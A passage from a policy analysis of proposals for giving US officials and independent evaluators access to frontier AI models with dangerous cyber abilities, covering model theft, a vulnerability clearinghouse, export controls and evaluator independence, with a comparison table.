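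The America First Policy Institute points out that spies may steal even an undisclosed model from its developer. The government would then face an attacker with a better model than any it had studied. This risk is a good reason to tell officials what the model can do, and perhaps to let them test it on the developer's computers. It is a weaker reason to store copies at several agencies, because each copy would need protection.

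### Flaws that agencies might keep

Executive Order 14409 also created a clearinghouse for software flaws, not for dangerous model abilities. The White House launched it as Gold Eagle, and Mondaq's *White House Launches Gold Eagle Initiative For Cybersecurity Vulnerability Coordination* reports that it has begun collecting flaws and deciding which to fix first. The announcement does not specify how long participants may withhold their findings or whether they will share every flaw in the same way.

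The NSA helped to set up this clearinghouse, and it may want to exploit a flaw abroad before the product's maker fixes it. The American government weighs such cases through its Vulnerabilities Equities Process, but outsiders rarely learn what it decides. A developer can protect itself and its customers by reporting a flaw to the maker and the government at the same time. The maker can then issue a patch even if the NSA would prefer to wait.

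### Restrictions that discourage cooperation

The export controls of June 2026 named Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The America First Policy Institute cites reports that a successor to Mythos finished training later that month and faced no controls. A company could conclude that officials restrict only the models they know about.

A safeguard bypass prompted the controls, so the case does not prove that access leads to restrictions. But developers still have an incentive to hide a model. Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) found a similar problem in *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, which compares ways of getting developers to protect their models from theft. They expected compulsory standards to achieve the most compliance but cost industry the most, and thought strict terms in a voluntary programme could deter companies from joining.

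Access to models probably involves the same choice. Officials could promise not to use results that a developer volunteers to restrict its model, but that promise would be hard to keep if a test showed that the model could shut down hospitals. A government that wants to see every dangerous model will therefore probably have to make access compulsory.

### Testers who depend on developers

Accenture will be paid to evaluate Anthropic, and the two companies already run a joint business group. According to Tom's Guide, a group of evaluators has published an open letter arguing that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Anthropic is also discussing trials with non-profit groups that would use their own funds.

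A tester that takes no money still needs access, which UK AISI lost for Mythos 5.1. A tester that fears losing access to the next model has a reason to soften its report on the current one. A legal right to test the next model would remove that fear.

The table shows what officials or evaluators would learn from each proposal. "Possibly" means that an organisation could learn how a model performs against real targets by running it on its own systems.

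| Proposal | That a model exists | Test results | Real targets | What users do | Direct report to a cyber agency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clearinghouse for dangerous abilities | Yes | Yes | Possibly | No | Yes, to CISA |
| Reporting shared with other developers | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Suggested |
| Access to undisclosed models | Yes | Yes | Possibly | No | Yes, to the NSA if compulsory; probably if voluntary |
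| Monthly reports on undisclosed models | Yes | Developer's own | No | No | Yes, to the NSA |
| Outside assessors for the classified test | No | More reliable | No | No | Yes, to the NSA |
| Published criteria for trusted partners | No | No | Possibly, for partners | No | No |
| Evaluators inside companies | Yes | Yes | No | Partly | None known |
| White House accord | Not required | Not required | No | No | None known |
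| Illinois and New York laws | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | None known |
| Amodei's compulsory tests | Before release | Yes | No | No | Agency not named |
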